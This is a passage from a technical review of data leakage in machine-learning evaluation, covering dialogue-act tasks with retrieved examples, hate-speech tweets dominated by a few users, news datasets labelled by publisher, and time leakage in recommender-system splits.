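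The size of the effect depends on the model. A nearest-neighbour classifier gained 0.2009 on SGD continuations, about seven times as much as the word-based classifier, but its total under the row-level split fell by 0.0903. Results for RoBERTa, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on the task, were inconclusive in all three collections, so the experiment does not establish whether it copies the preceding label. On AMI, RoBERTa did gain somewhat from having other rows of the same meeting in training.

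Researchers who already have scores from a row-level split can look for the effect without retraining. They can compare test rows whose preceding row was in training with those whose preceding row was not, separately for continuations and transitions. For continuations, the differences were 0.0316 on SGD, 0.0898 on STAR and 0.2247 on AMI, fairly close to the randomised estimates.

### Retrieved examples

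A language model can get a neighbouring row's label without being trained on the dataset. In a common set-up, a search program finds labelled rows similar to the test row and adds them to the prompt as examples. If the search pool includes earlier rows from the test dialogue, the program is likely to find them because they share many turns with the test row.

Amini and colleagues tested this with two models of about seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each prompt had four examples, chosen from a pool by TF-IDF, which compares texts by their shared words and gives rare words more weight. One pool included earlier rows of the test dialogue, and the other excluded the whole dialogue. For each model, they used two samples of 750 test rows from SGD and two from AMI. The table shows how results changed when the pool included the test dialogue.

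| Collection and model | Log probability of the right act, continuations | Log probability of the right act, transitions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, Qwen | +0.46 | −0.63 | −1.1 points |
| SGD, Mistral | +0.55 | −0.76 | −3.8 points |
| AMI, Qwen | +2.58 | −0.55 | +3.6 points |
| AMI, Mistral | +2.40 | −0.86 | +2.0 points |

A change of 2.58 means the probability of the right act rose about thirteenfold, yet overall accuracy rose by less than 4 points. On AMI transitions, both models predicted the previous act much more often when the pool included the test meeting. For Qwen, the share rose from 10% to 34% in the first sample and from 14% to 38% in the second. On SGD, it rose by less than 5 points.

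The evidence is stronger for AMI than for SGD. The effects had the same directions in both samples, but some SGD estimates were too uncertain to exclude zero, and Qwen's SGD results only partly met the criteria set in advance. In a smaller exploratory test on STAR, Qwen gained on continuations without a detectable loss on transitions. Both models were also poor at the AMI task, and a model that is better at the task may copy less. With retrieved examples, the two models were right 11% to 16% of the time, while repeating the previous act would have been right 23% of the time.

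The search method affects how often the leak occurs. With TF-IDF, the preceding row was among the four examples for 97.6% of SGD, 99.3% of AMI and 75.6% of STAR test rows. With a second method, which compares texts by numerical representations from a neural network, the figures were 43.2%, 83.9% and 27.2%. Amini and colleagues did not run the language models on the examples from the second method, so that method's effect on scores is unknown.

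Much of the effect came from the label. When the researchers put the previous act's label on a similar row from another dialogue, continuation scores rose in every comparison. Earlier text from the test dialogue also helped, even without a label. Using that text is legitimate if the model would have the conversation so far when it makes its prediction.

Excluding the test dialogue from the example pool seems to have little effect on accuracy. On SGD, Qwen's accuracy in the first sample was 26.1% without examples, 34.6% with random examples and 51.6% with examples retrieved from other dialogues. Adding the test dialogue to the pool did not detectably improve accuracy for either model.

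### How often published studies split by window

Amini and colleagues also reviewed 78 dialogue studies from 2019 to 2026 that gave their models a window of context.

| What the study split by | Studies |
|---|---|
| Individual windows or rows | 4 |
| Not clearly stated | 22 |
| Whole dialogues, or an official grouped split | 46 |
| Different units in different parts of the study | 6 |

Only 5% of the studies were confirmed cases, but more than a quarter were unclear, and most of these were about counselling or medicine. The sample may not represent the whole literature, and a window-level split doesn't prove that a study's results are wrong.

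One of the four confirmed cases is a 2019 study by Koji Tanaka and colleagues, who cut 1,155 telephone conversations into 212,367 overlapping windows of five turns and split the windows at random 80/10/10. The window before a test window therefore had an 80% chance of being in the training set. The model also received the true dialogue acts of earlier turns as input, so the act it had to predict had a 99.97% chance of appearing in the input to at least one training window. The effect on the reported accuracy of 69.7% is unknown. Amini and colleagues could not repeat the study because the code and the exact split are unavailable, and they did not re-run any other published system.

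### A rule for training sets and example pools

If a test is meant to support claims about new dialogues, a pool of retrieved examples needs the same protection against leakage as a training set, because its labels also reach the model. Splitting by dialogue before cutting the windows does not prevent leakage if the pool also contains test dialogues. The search should skip every row from the test dialogue and any duplicate of it, including later rows in the conversation.

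The filter should use the same group identifier as the split. If the claim is about new personas, the pool must exclude every dialogue with the test persona. If it is about new sessions with a known person, as in Recon, only the test session must be excluded. In the AMI experiment, including other meetings of the same participants in the pool did not detectably change Qwen's overall accuracy, but this result covers only one model on one task and does not justify ignoring speakers in general.

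When testing predictions for later turns in an ongoing dialogue, the model may use earlier acts if the deployed system would have access to them. A booking assistant has access to its own previous acts, but nobody labels the acts during a meeting, so a meeting model would have to rely on its own earlier predictions. Where the previous act is available, the baseline to beat is repeating it. In either case, separate scores for continuations and transitions show whether a model does much more than repeat the previous act.

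## Posts and news: authors, publishers and articles

In dialogue, copying a neighbouring row's label often misleads the model because the next turn may have a different function. On social media and in news, all rows from one author or publisher may have the same label. Some people post abuse repeatedly, and many news datasets give every article its publisher's label. A model that recognises the author or publisher will then nearly always predict the right label.

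### Two users who wrote most of the hate

A well-known case is a collection of about 16,000 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016, each labelled as racist, sexist or neither. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) examined the 14,949 tweets that were still available to download, of which 4,839 were hateful. Only 8 of the 1,590 users had written racist tweets, and one of those 8 wrote 96% of the racist tweets. Another user wrote 44% of the sexist tweets, and together the two wrote about 65% of the hateful tweets.

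*Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) had already reported that one user wrote 1,927 racist tweets and two others wrote 1,320 and 964 sexist tweets. Arango and colleagues then tested how this skew affects scores.

Arango and colleagues began with a thought experiment in which a rule ignores the text and labels every tweet by the first user as racist, every tweet by the second as sexist and everything else as harmless. If these two users wrote nothing harmless, the rule produces no false alarms and correctly labels 96% of the racist tweets and 44% of the sexist ones. Its F1 is then 98% for racism, 61% for sexism and 92% for harmless tweets. They put the overall F1 at 87%, which matches an average weighted by class size. Macro F1, the plain average over the classes, would be about 84%.

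### Re-testing two published systems

Arango and colleagues then re-tested two systems with published F1 scores of 93% and 94%. The first, by Pinkesh Badjatiya and colleagues (2017), learns a vector for each word, averages the vectors in each tweet and classifies the result with decision trees. The second, by Sweta Agrawal and Amit Awekar (2018), is a neural network that processes each tweet in both directions. The published code reproduced the high scores, but each system had an error unrelated to users.

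Badjatiya and colleagues had learned their word vectors from the labels of all the tweets, including the test tweets. Agrawal and Awekar had included each hateful tweet three times before splitting the data. Arango and colleagues calculated that with 15% of the rows in the test set, 38% of hateful tweets would have copies in both the training and test sets, and that a model could reach an F1 of 66% just by recognising them. This understates the problem, because if a copy is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other two is in training is 1 − 0.15², or 98%. A model that labelled a test tweet hateful whenever it had seen it in training would therefore reach an F1 of about 99%.

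The table shows the macro F1 of both systems after each correction. SemEval is a separate collection of 9,000 tweets about immigrants and women.

| Training and test data | Badjatiya's system | Agrawal and Awekar's system |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, replicated | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Other errors fixed, users still on both sides | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No user on both sides | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Trained on the original tweets, tested on SemEval | 47.5 | 47.2 |
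| Repaired collection, no user on both sides | 78.4 | 75.8 |
| Trained on the repaired collection, tested on SemEval | 51.6 | 54.1 |

Removing familiar users may not fully explain the falls of 29 and 45 points between the second and third rows, because other things changed too. The first two rows are for three classes and the others are for two, because Arango and colleagues merged racism and sexism into "hateful".

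The mix of labels also changed. Arango and colleagues averaged results over three hand-chosen splits, whose test sets contain 33%, 59% and 66% hateful tweets, compared with 32% in the original collection. Labelling every tweet as harmless would give an average macro F1 of about 32% on these test sets, so the second system, which scored 34.9%, had learned almost nothing that helped with new users.

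One reason for the low scores may be that few people wrote the hateful tweets used for training. In the first division, at most four people wrote all 4,099 of them. The most prolific racist user was in the training set in all three divisions, which left very few racist tweets to test on. The low scores show that models trained on so few authors fail on other people's tweets, but they don't show how much of the earlier scores came from recognising users.

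Chaudhry and Lease (2020), in *You Are What You Tweet*, make a cleaner comparison by keeping the classes the same and changing only the split. They used a corrected version of Badjatiya's system. The table shows macro F1 for the Waseem and Hovy tweets, a collection by Thomas Davidson and colleagues, and the repaired collection of Arango and colleagues.

| Collection | Split by tweet | Split by user | Difference |
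|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 80.3 | 61.1 | −19.2 |
| Davidson and colleagues | 69.9 | 68.8 | −1.1 |
| Repaired collection | 82.0 | 75.7 | −6.3 |

By then, only 10,103 of the Waseem and Hovy tweets were still available, and only six were racist, so Chaudhry and Lease tested only for sexism. Even without the prolific racist user, the score fell by 19 points. In the Davidson collection, 566 of the 741 users wrote at least one hateful tweet, with an average of about two each. Knowing the author therefore reveals much less about the label, which probably explains why the split hardly mattered there.

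Some newer studies split the data by user from the start. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) uses five-fold cross-validation by user. A second evaluation trains on 3,343 users whose first observed post was before 2022 and tests on 2,994 who appeared later, so it also tests the model under changes in the platform and its language.

### Repairing the collection

To reduce the influence of prolific users, Arango and colleagues kept at most 250 tweets per user in each class. This left 5,576 tweets, of which 1,490 were hateful. They then added 1,430 hateful tweets from the Davidson collection, under the same cap.

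When no user appeared in both the training and test sets, the two systems scored 78.4% and 75.8% on the repaired collection. These scores may still be too high, because every tweet taken from the Davidson collection is hateful. That collection came from a search for words in a hate-speech lexicon, so a model could learn to recognise tweets from the collection instead of hate speech. Splitting by user doesn't prevent this, because the shortcut also works on tweets from new users.

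The SemEval results are also less clear than they look. F1 for hateful tweets rose from about 21% to 53% for the first system and from about 22% to 62% for the second, which Arango and colleagues see as evidence of better generalisation. But 42% of SemEval tweets are hateful, so labelling every tweet hateful would give an F1 of 59%. The repaired models label far more tweets as hateful than the original ones, and their accuracy fell from 60.8% to 51.7% and from 59.7% to 55.5%. Macro F1 rose by 4 and 7 points, so there may be a real but modest improvement.

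### Publishers with one label each

Datasets for detecting unreliable news often label publishers instead of articles, because checking each article takes too long. Each article then gets its publisher's label, as in the toy example where each user has a constant label. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, using the 2018 edition of NELA, a large collection of articles from news sites. The labels came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates publishers.

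One study compared splitting articles at random with splitting them by publisher. It used equal numbers of reliable and unreliable articles, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. RoBERTa, given the headline and the article, reached 96.9% accuracy with the random split and 80.4% with the split by publisher.

The second figure is an average over five random choices of publishers. The standard deviation was 11.9 points, and individual runs ranged from below 60% to over 90%. A single split by publisher could therefore have suggested anything from near-failure to hardly any leakage.

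To find out how much a model could gain by recognising publishers, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the labels among the sites and went back to the random split. All the articles from a reliable site might now be labelled unreliable. The new labels didn't depend on an article's quality, so a model could beat 50% only by learning which label each site had. RoBERTa still reached 95.0%. Chaibub Neto and colleagues similarly shuffled diagnoses between people.

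The shuffled labels show that the model can memorise publishers, but not that it does so when the labels are real. The formulas from the toy example give a rough check. Setting the accuracy on shuffled labels equal to (1 + r)/2 gives r, the share of articles whose publisher the model recognises. The accuracy on real labels with a random split should then be r + (1 − r)a, where a is the accuracy on new publishers.

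| Model | Shuffled labels | New publishers | Implied r | Predicted score, random split | Actual score, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, headlines | 66.3% | 67.2% | 33% | 77.9% | 77.5% |
| RoBERTa, headlines | 74.4% | 70.4% | 49% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| RoBERTa, headlines and articles | 95.0% | 80.4% | 90% | 98.1% | 96.9% |

The predictions are within about a point of the actual scores, as expected if the models recognised publishers just as often with the real labels. The close fit may be partly luck, since the scores on new publishers vary so much.

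Zhou and colleagues also tried to explain why some new publishers' sites were easier to classify than others. For each site, they divided its distance from the nearest training site with the opposite label by its distance from the nearest one with the same label. On all four distance measures, this ratio was about twice as high for the ten sites with the best accuracy as for the ten with the worst. They concluded that a new site is easier to classify if it resembles a known site with the same label. This is plausible, but they measured distance with RoBERTa's internal representation after training, and a model that classifies a site correctly will tend to place it near others with that label anyway.

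### Does the date matter?

News data has another possible shortcut, because many publishers cover the same event within a few days. Over two days in October 2018, more than 60 sources in NELA published over 100 articles about a trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. A model could associate the event with one article's label and apply that label to the others.

Zhou and colleagues trained models on articles from 2018 and tested them on each month of 2019. Accuracy showed no clear trend as the time between training and test articles grew. They suggest that the models may not memorise events, or that reliable and unreliable sites cover the same events, in which case knowing the event wouldn't reveal the label. The experiment is better evidence about how accuracy changes over a year than about the effect of overlapping dates, because none of the monthly tests shared dates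 with the training set. Zhou and colleagues still recommend splitting by both publisher and date, since stronger models might memorise more and a major event could change the results.

### A corpus with one reliable publisher

A corpus can't be split by publisher if all the articles in one class come from a single publisher. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited the popular ISOT fake-news corpus, on which studies routinely report accuracies above 98%. All 21,417 real articles come from the news agency Reuters, while the 23,481 fake articles come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Any real articles in the training and test sets therefore share a publisher. The fake articles can't be split by publisher either, because the corpus doesn't name their publishers.

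Verma found three obvious shortcuts. The subject field has different values for real and fake articles, so a classifier given only this field gets an F1 of 1.000. The name "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. With a random split, 19.4% of test articles have an exact copy in the training set.

Removing the agency name and the duplicates barely lowered the score of a logistic regression model that didn't use the subject field, from 0.994 to 0.981. The model still scored 0.926 after Verma also deleted the 1,000 words that most influenced its decisions. The remaining clues, such as how an agency attributes statements or a website credits pictures, are spread throughout the writing style, so deleting words can't replace a split by publisher.

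As a partial substitute, Verma trained on some subjects and tested on others. This lowered the share of fake articles from 46% to 12%, which affects F1 even if the model is no worse at telling fake articles from real ones. Arango and colleagues' comparison had a similar problem, but Verma also calculated F1 on samples with the original share of fake articles. The table compares the best linear model with DistilBERT.

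| Measure | Linear, random split | Linear, new subjects | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 as measured | 0.991 | 0.807 | 0.999 | 0.259 |
| F1 with the original mix | 0.991 | 0.943 | 0.999 | 0.689 |
| AUC | 0.9995 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.965 |

Most of the linear model's drop came from the changed mix of fake and real articles. DistilBERT was better on the random split but much worse on new subjects, where it labelled nearly everything as fake. Its AUC of 0.965 means it still ranked most fake articles above real ones, so a different cut-off would have helped. Average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks fake articles first, also depends on how common fake articles are, so Verma isn't quite right to cite its fall as unaffected by the mix. AUC is the safer comparison.

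DistilBERT's validation F1 was 0.9995, because the validation articles had the same subjects as the training articles. Researchers who relied on that score would have missed the failure. Results were similar across five random seeds.

Splitting by date did not reveal the problem either. With the original mix, the linear model's F1 stayed at 0.991, presumably because the publishers' styles changed little over the period. On LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked political statements, all three models Verma tried had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57, close to guessing. Those statements average 18 words, while the ISOT articles average 415, so the change of format may explain part of the failure.

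### Holding out publishers, topics and events separately

A topic split like Verma's changes several things at once. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) separate these changes better in *Yesterday's News* with misinfo-general, a benchmark of 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, taken from the NELA collections for 2017 to 2022. They removed duplicates, masked publishers' references to themselves and relabelled all the publishers.

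They trained DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model, with most of its weights fixed. The table shows its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. "Familiar" articles are validation articles of the same kind as the training data.

| What is new in the test | Familiar articles | Test articles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
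| The year, with the same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| The event (COVID-19) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| The topic | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| The publisher | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience publishers | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| "Questionable" publishers | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Testing on new publishers lowered the score by about 0.1, while testing on a new event made no difference. Holding out a whole type of publisher often lowered the score more, probably because no similar publishers were left in training. However, the two columns come from different articles, so some drops may be due to harder test rows. In a separate analysis, for example, the model's typical accuracy was 31% on questionable publishers that lean right and 46% on those that lean left.

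The test on new publishers holds out the publishers with the fewest articles, so it may also be too easy or too hard for some purposes. Verhoeven and colleagues note that the larger publishers in this held-out group can hide poor results on the smaller ones.

The performance gap between familiar and new publishers depended heavily on the number of publishers in training. When Verhoeven and colleagues kept only the most prolific publisher of each type, the gap grew from 0.1 to about 0.5, even though hundreds of thousands of training articles remained. Adding more articles from the same few publishers therefore doesn't make up for having so few, and the same is probably true of the Waseem and Hovy tweets, which came from a handful of users.

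Verhoeven and colleagues also trained the model to predict an article's publisher, and it scored only 0.18. They infer that recognising publishers can't fully explain its results. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because identifying one publisher among hundreds is harder than detecting whether an article resembles those of reliable publishers. Shuffling the labels among publishers, as Zhou and colleagues did, would test this more directly.

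A publisher's identity matters less if its articles have many different labels. The task in *FrenchNews-7* (2026) is to identify which of seven newspaper desks, such as sport or economics, handled an article. The language model CamemBERT correctly classified 79.9% of 2,100 articles from four outlets absent from training. Human labels for 270 articles, assigned without seeing the outlet, matched the outlets' own labels 82.6% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. But *FrenchNews-7* warns that 37.8% of the training articles come from *Le Monde*, whose house style the model could learn.

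Researchers have for years tested models on publishers absent from the training data. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020) did this for a model that predicts whether articles lean left, centre or right, and found that training the model not to rely on features that reveal the publisher helped. *TRACE* (2025), a system that scores the reliability of web pages, splits its sources 80/10/10 and keeps all articles from a source in the same split.

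### Several rows from one article

If a dataset turns each article into many rows, such as questions, reader comments, text chunks or sentence pairs, the split has to group those rows by article ID or by something broader.

*ESNLIR* (Rodríguez, Perez and Manrique, 2025) describes a Spanish dataset of over seven million sentence pairs from 34 collections of news, books, legal documents and other texts. The task is to say whether the second sentence in a pair contrasts with the first, restates or specifies it, follows from it as a consequence, or has no close connection with it.

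A program found the pairs by searching for linking phrases. For example, if a sentence begins with "sin embargo" ("however"), the program pairs it with the text just before it and labels the pair as a contrast. To make unconnected pairs, it combines sentences from different paragraphs. It often reuses sentences from other pairs, so one sentence can appear in several rows with different labels.

With a row-level split, a model might see a sentence in a contrasting pair during training and in an unconnected pair during testing. Reusing the earlier label would then be wrong, much as copying the previous turn's label is in dialogue. But knowing an article's names and subject could help. Rodríguez and colleagues didn't test a row-level split, so it is unclear whether leakage would raise or lower the score.

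They avoided the problem by first assigning articles to the training, validation and test sets, then removing pairs from the more common classes until each set had the same number of pairs in every class. Articles contain different mixes of classes, so splitting an already balanced dataset by article would make it uneven again.

XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, scored 67.6% on the test set, where guessing would score 25%. Most of the test pairs come from collections that also supplied training articles, so this score mainly reflects performance on new articles from familiar sources. Rodríguez and colleagues kept nine collections entirely for testing, and accuracy on these ranged from 51.5% for interviews with a truth commission to 74.4% for a set of clinical texts.

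Splitting by article can still cause leakage when several articles cover the same event. BASIL is a dataset of 300 news articles, three on each of 100 events, with labels for biased sentences. An earlier study split its roughly 7,900 sentences (about 26 per article) individually. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) calls this a type of leakage, since knowing which sentences are biased could help a model spot similar ones in the same article or in another about the same event. It therefore keeps all three articles on an event together. *Detecting Media Bias in News Articles using Gaussian Bias Distributions* (2020) tests models with and without events shared between the training and test sets to see how much the models depend on that overlap.

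Splitting by article ID can also separate parts of the same story if a publisher releases them as separate articles. Avram and Ţurcaş had this problem with literary texts and grouped the parts of each work by author and base title. The same method could work for a news series, but not for updated reports with new headlines, which have to be matched by comparing their text.

### When identity is a legitimate signal

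One objection to these splits is that moderators know who wrote a post or published an article. People who have posted hate speech before are more likely to do so again, and a newspaper's record is reasonable evidence about its next article. Verhoeven and colleagues treat estimating a publisher's reliability as a separate task. Even Arango and colleagues argue that hate-speech detection is about users as well as language. They asked the SemEval organisers which tweets had the same author, but the organisers declined, citing privacy and arguing that the task should be about language.

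The objection is right about what a deployed system may use, but it doesn't justify a row-level split. If every article has its publisher's label, a list of known publishers classifies all their articles correctly, and a model that reads the text can at best match it. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a platform can use such a list to block known unreliable sites, which leaves the new ones for the model to classify.

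A publisher's label is also only a rough guide to individual articles. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an accurate *Daily Mail* report that counts as unreliable because of the site's rating. Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles from different types of publisher and judged only 30 of them likely or almost certain to lack credibility. Of those 30, 26 came from publishers in the questionable or conspiracy categories. If the claim is about whether articles are true, the test needs labels for individual articles, however the researchers split the data.

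Users' posts vary more, so a user's history can add information that a list can't. Chaudhry and Lease argue that researchers should model this history deliberately. With a row-level split, the amount of history for each user depends on how many of their tweets happen to land in the training set. Chaudhry and Lease instead gave their model up to 20 of the author's recent tweets as an extra input, which also works for authors who aren't in the training set.

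On the Waseem and Hovy tweets, this history raised macro F1 from 80.3% to 87.6% with a split by tweet, but only from 61.1% to 63.6% with a split by user. The larger gain probably came partly from making familiar authors easier to recognise. With a split by user, the history made almost no difference on the other two collections. The extra tweets were the latest available and may have been posted after the tweet being classified, so even the small gain may overstate what a live system could achieve. Chaudhry and Lease worry that a user who has stopped posting hate could remain under suspicion, and suggest giving older tweets less weight.

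No split of a benchmark can make a publisher new to a large language model whose pretraining data covered it. On a sample of 28,000 articles from misinfo-general, the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and DeepSeek Reasoner scored 0.46 and 0.52 without training on the benchmark, compared with 0.41 for the models that Verhoeven and colleagues had trained. Their written reasoning often mentioned publishers and people quoted in the article, and seemed to draw on prior knowledge of how reliable they were. Testing such models on new publishers requires publishers that appeared after their training data ended.

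## Recommendation data: users, items and time

A recommender system chooses which films, products or articles to show a user. Each row of its data records that one user clicked, bought or rated one item, and the task is to predict which other items that user will choose. Splitting by user, which puts all of a person's rows in either the training set or the test set, works for hate-speech detection because a model can classify a message without information about its author. If a recommender's data is split this way, the model has no history for the test users and can only recommend to them what it recommends to everyone.

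### New users need some history

Many recommenders learn a vector, or list of numbers, for every user and every item. The score of item i for user u is the dot product p_u · q_i of their vectors, and the model recommends the items with the highest scores. Training adjusts each user's vector to fit that user's rows. A user with no rows in the training set has either no vector or only a random initial one, so the model cannot give them meaningful scores.

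The solution is to give the model some of the test user's clicks as input and hide the rest. In this hypothetical example, the training data comes from four readers, and Mara is the test user.

| Reader | Football | Cycling | Elections | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Clicked | Clicked | | |
| Jon | Clicked | Clicked | Clicked | |
| Kim | | | Clicked | Clicked |
| Lea | | | Clicked | Clicked |
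| Mara | Clicked (input) | Clicked (hidden) | | |

If the model has no data about Mara, its best prediction is the most popular article, the one on elections, which is wrong. Both training readers who clicked on football also clicked on cycling, while only one of them clicked on elections. When the model is given Mara's click on football, it therefore recommends the cycling article, which is right.

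A model with one vector per user can do this too. The article vectors stay as training left them, and the program fits a new vector p to Mara's input. If the input is a single click on article i, a common method is to minimise

(1 − p·q_i)² + λ|p|²,

where λ is a penalty that keeps p small. The solution is p = q_i / (|q_i|² + λ), which gives any other article j the score

q_i·q_j / (|q_i|² + λ).

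The model therefore ranks the remaining articles by how closely their vectors match the vector of the article she clicked. Some newer models need no fitting because they infer a user's tastes from the list of clicks each time.

The designer of such a test must decide how many clicks to reveal, since a model that does well with fifty may do badly with two. The revealed clicks should come before the hidden ones and, as with the new users in the LaMP benchmark, stay out of the shared training. In *SplitLight*, which introduces a tool for auditing recommendation data, Volodkevich, Anikin and colleagues (2026) therefore ask researchers to state which rows they used for training, which they gave the model as test input, which it had to predict and which they left out.

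Tests of this kind seem to be rare. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) surveys 517 papers and counts each dataset in a paper separately, for a total of 1,497 cases. It groups designs that separate users and then divide their histories with cross-validation and other custom methods, and this whole category makes up 4.1% of cases. Many studies instead delete test rows whose user or item does not occur in training. That is reasonable for a claim about known users, but a claim about new users needs the people it removes.

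### Why a split by user can still leak

Suppose a news site publishes an article at noon, and a test user visits at one o'clock, when the article has ten clicks. By evening it has 5,000. If the training set includes the evening's clicks, the model's prediction for the one o'clock visit can draw on popularity the article had not yet gained. Splitting by user does not prevent this, because the later clicks come from other users.

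Even the simplest recommender, which offers everyone the most popular items, can leak in this way. Sun (2023), in *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint*, points out that researchers usually measure popularity by counting all the clicks in the training set, which may cover ten years. Real bestseller lists cover only the last hour, week or month. The usual count therefore includes clicks made after the recommendation and overweights old favourites. In an earlier study that Sun cites, a realistic definition of popularity improved the method's results on the film-rating dataset MovieLens by at least 70%. A new model that beats the usual version may therefore have beaten an unnecessarily weak baseline.

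Later clicks can also make users look alike. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with three users in *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*. The model has to predict user A's last interaction, which is with item X at time t₁. User B was active both before and after t₁. User C rated only items that became available after t₁.

| User | Items rated by A and B | Item X | Items rated by B and C |
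|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rated | To predict | Not yet available |
| B | Rated | | Rated |
| C | | | Rated |

The model learns that A resembles B, and that B resembles C, because each pair has rated items in common. It infers that A also resembles C and may recommend C's items to A, although none of those items existed at t₁. Ji and colleagues use a leave-last-out split in this example, but holding out A as a new user would not prevent the leakage. If the model trained on the complete histories of B and C and received A's early ratings as input, it could make the same inference.

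Their comparison of four common splits therefore lists the split by user among those that leak:

| Split | Test rows | Keeps each user's rows in order | Keeps everyone's rows in order | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row-level | A random share of all rows | No | No | Yes |
| By user | All rows of randomly chosen users | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-last-out | Each user's last row | Yes | No | Yes |
| Time split | All rows after one date | No | Yes | No |

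The "no" for the time split in the third column is hard to understand, since splitting at a single date also puts each user's earlier rows before their later ones. It may refer to the order of rows within the training set, which many models ignore.

A time split stops the leak only if the same cut-off date applies to everything else the model uses. *Ocean4Rec* (2026), which reorders lists of recommended videos, sets its cut-off at March 31, 2026 and tests on clicks from April 1 to 27. It also applies the cut-off to the user profiles, the lists of candidate videos and the calculation of each video's age. A language model writes descriptions of the videos without using any viewing figures.

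### Adding the future one year at a time

Ji and colleagues measured the effect of later data using ten years of interactions from each of four datasets: MovieLens-25M, Yelp reviews of businesses, and Amazon reviews of music and of electronics. The test rows were the last interactions of users who stopped in year 5. In the first run, the model trained on years 1 to 4 and the other rows of year 5. Each later run added another year, up to year 10. They then repeated this for users who stopped in year 7.

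The experiments tested four models. BPR learns user and item vectors by comparing pairs of items, and NeuMF adds a neural network to this approach. LightGCN treats users and items as a network, and SASRec reads each user's interactions as a sequence. Each model recommended 20 items per test row.

All four models recommended items that did not yet exist. When the training data ran to year 10, NeuMF's recommendations for electronics in the year 5 test included 2,655 such items, about 20% of the total. On MovieLens, BPR never recommended more than 22, out of about 63,000. The number did not rise steadily as years were added to the training data. For SASRec on electronics, it was 216 with one extra year, 625 with two and 12 with five.

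An item that does not exist yet can't be the right answer, so recommending it wastes a place in the list and lowers the score. Later data can also raise the score by showing which items go together. The table shows the lowest and highest change in NDCG@20 across the five runs with extra years, relative to the run without them. NDCG is higher when the right item is nearer the top of the list.

| Dataset | BPR | NeuMF | LightGCN | SASRec |
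|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-25M | −6.3% to +5.5% | −1.5% to +2.0% | −9.3% to +6.8% | −5.4% to +16.8% |
| Yelp | −13.9% to +15.4% | −6.6% to +18.3% | −0.5% to +8.0% | −29.0% to −0.6% |
| Amazon music | +23.6% to +51.8% | +40.2% to +89.5% | +1.9% to +32.7% | −3.4% to +6.3% |
| Amazon electronics | +10.3% to +22.0% | −35.5% to +13.8% | −7.7% to +24.1% | −3.3% to +73.0% |

Ji and colleagues conclude that the effect of leakage is unpredictable, but each extra year of data also made the training set larger. For Amazon music, it grew from 18,283 rows to 114,004, so part of the 89.5% gain could come from having six times as much data, regardless of its date. Replacing old rows with later ones to keep the size constant would have separated the two effects. The Amazon test sets are also small, with 829 rows for music and 652 for electronics, so chance may explain some of the variation in the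 results.

The run without extra years still has some leakage, because a user whose data ends in March of year 5 is tested with a model trained on other users' rows from that December. The comparison may therefore miss some of the effect.

The researchers also checked whether later data changed the recommendations themselves. They trained the same model seven times with different random seeds and measured how much the recommended lists overlapped. They then compared lists from models trained with and without later data. The more years they added, the less the lists overlapped with the original ones, and the difference was larger than the random seeds could explain. Again, some of the difference may be due to the larger training sets.

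The order of the models changed too. On MovieLens, LightGCN was last of the four without extra years and second with all of them. But SASRec was the best model on MovieLens in every run, and LightGCN was the best on Yelp. With all ten years, the winner was the same as without extra years on every dataset except Amazon music, where BPR overtook LightGCN. The order below first place is much less reliable, but Ji and colleagues go too far for their own results when they call comparisons under such conditions "impractical and meaningless".

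### How researchers have split recommendation data

Ji and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 85 papers from leading conferences between 2017 and 2019. Of these, 53.7% used a random split, 28% used leave-one-out and 12.3% used a time split. Sun counted 88 papers from RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems, between 2020 and 2022. Random splits were used in 34.1% of them, leave-last-out or similar splits in 25%, and a split at a single date in 19.5%. Another 17% tested on simulated users, mostly because their learning method required it.

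The two surveys cover different conferences, so they don't prove that practice improved. Practice had hardly changed by 2024 in research on sequential recommendation, which predicts a user's next item from the order of earlier ones. In *Time to Split*, Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) looked at 75 such papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 77.3% used leave-last-out. Only 6.7% used a time split in which the model had to predict the next item.

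The same name can refer to different splits. In the survey by Mancino and colleagues, 21.2% of cases use random leave-one-out and 14.5% use the version that holds out each user's last item, so the term "leave-one-out" alone doesn't identify the split. "Temporal hold-out", used in 12.3% of cases, can refer to either a single date for everyone or a separate date for each user, and only the single date prevents leakage from other users' later rows. In 3.7% of cases, the researchers could not tell how the data had been split.

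### Leave-last-out compared with a time split

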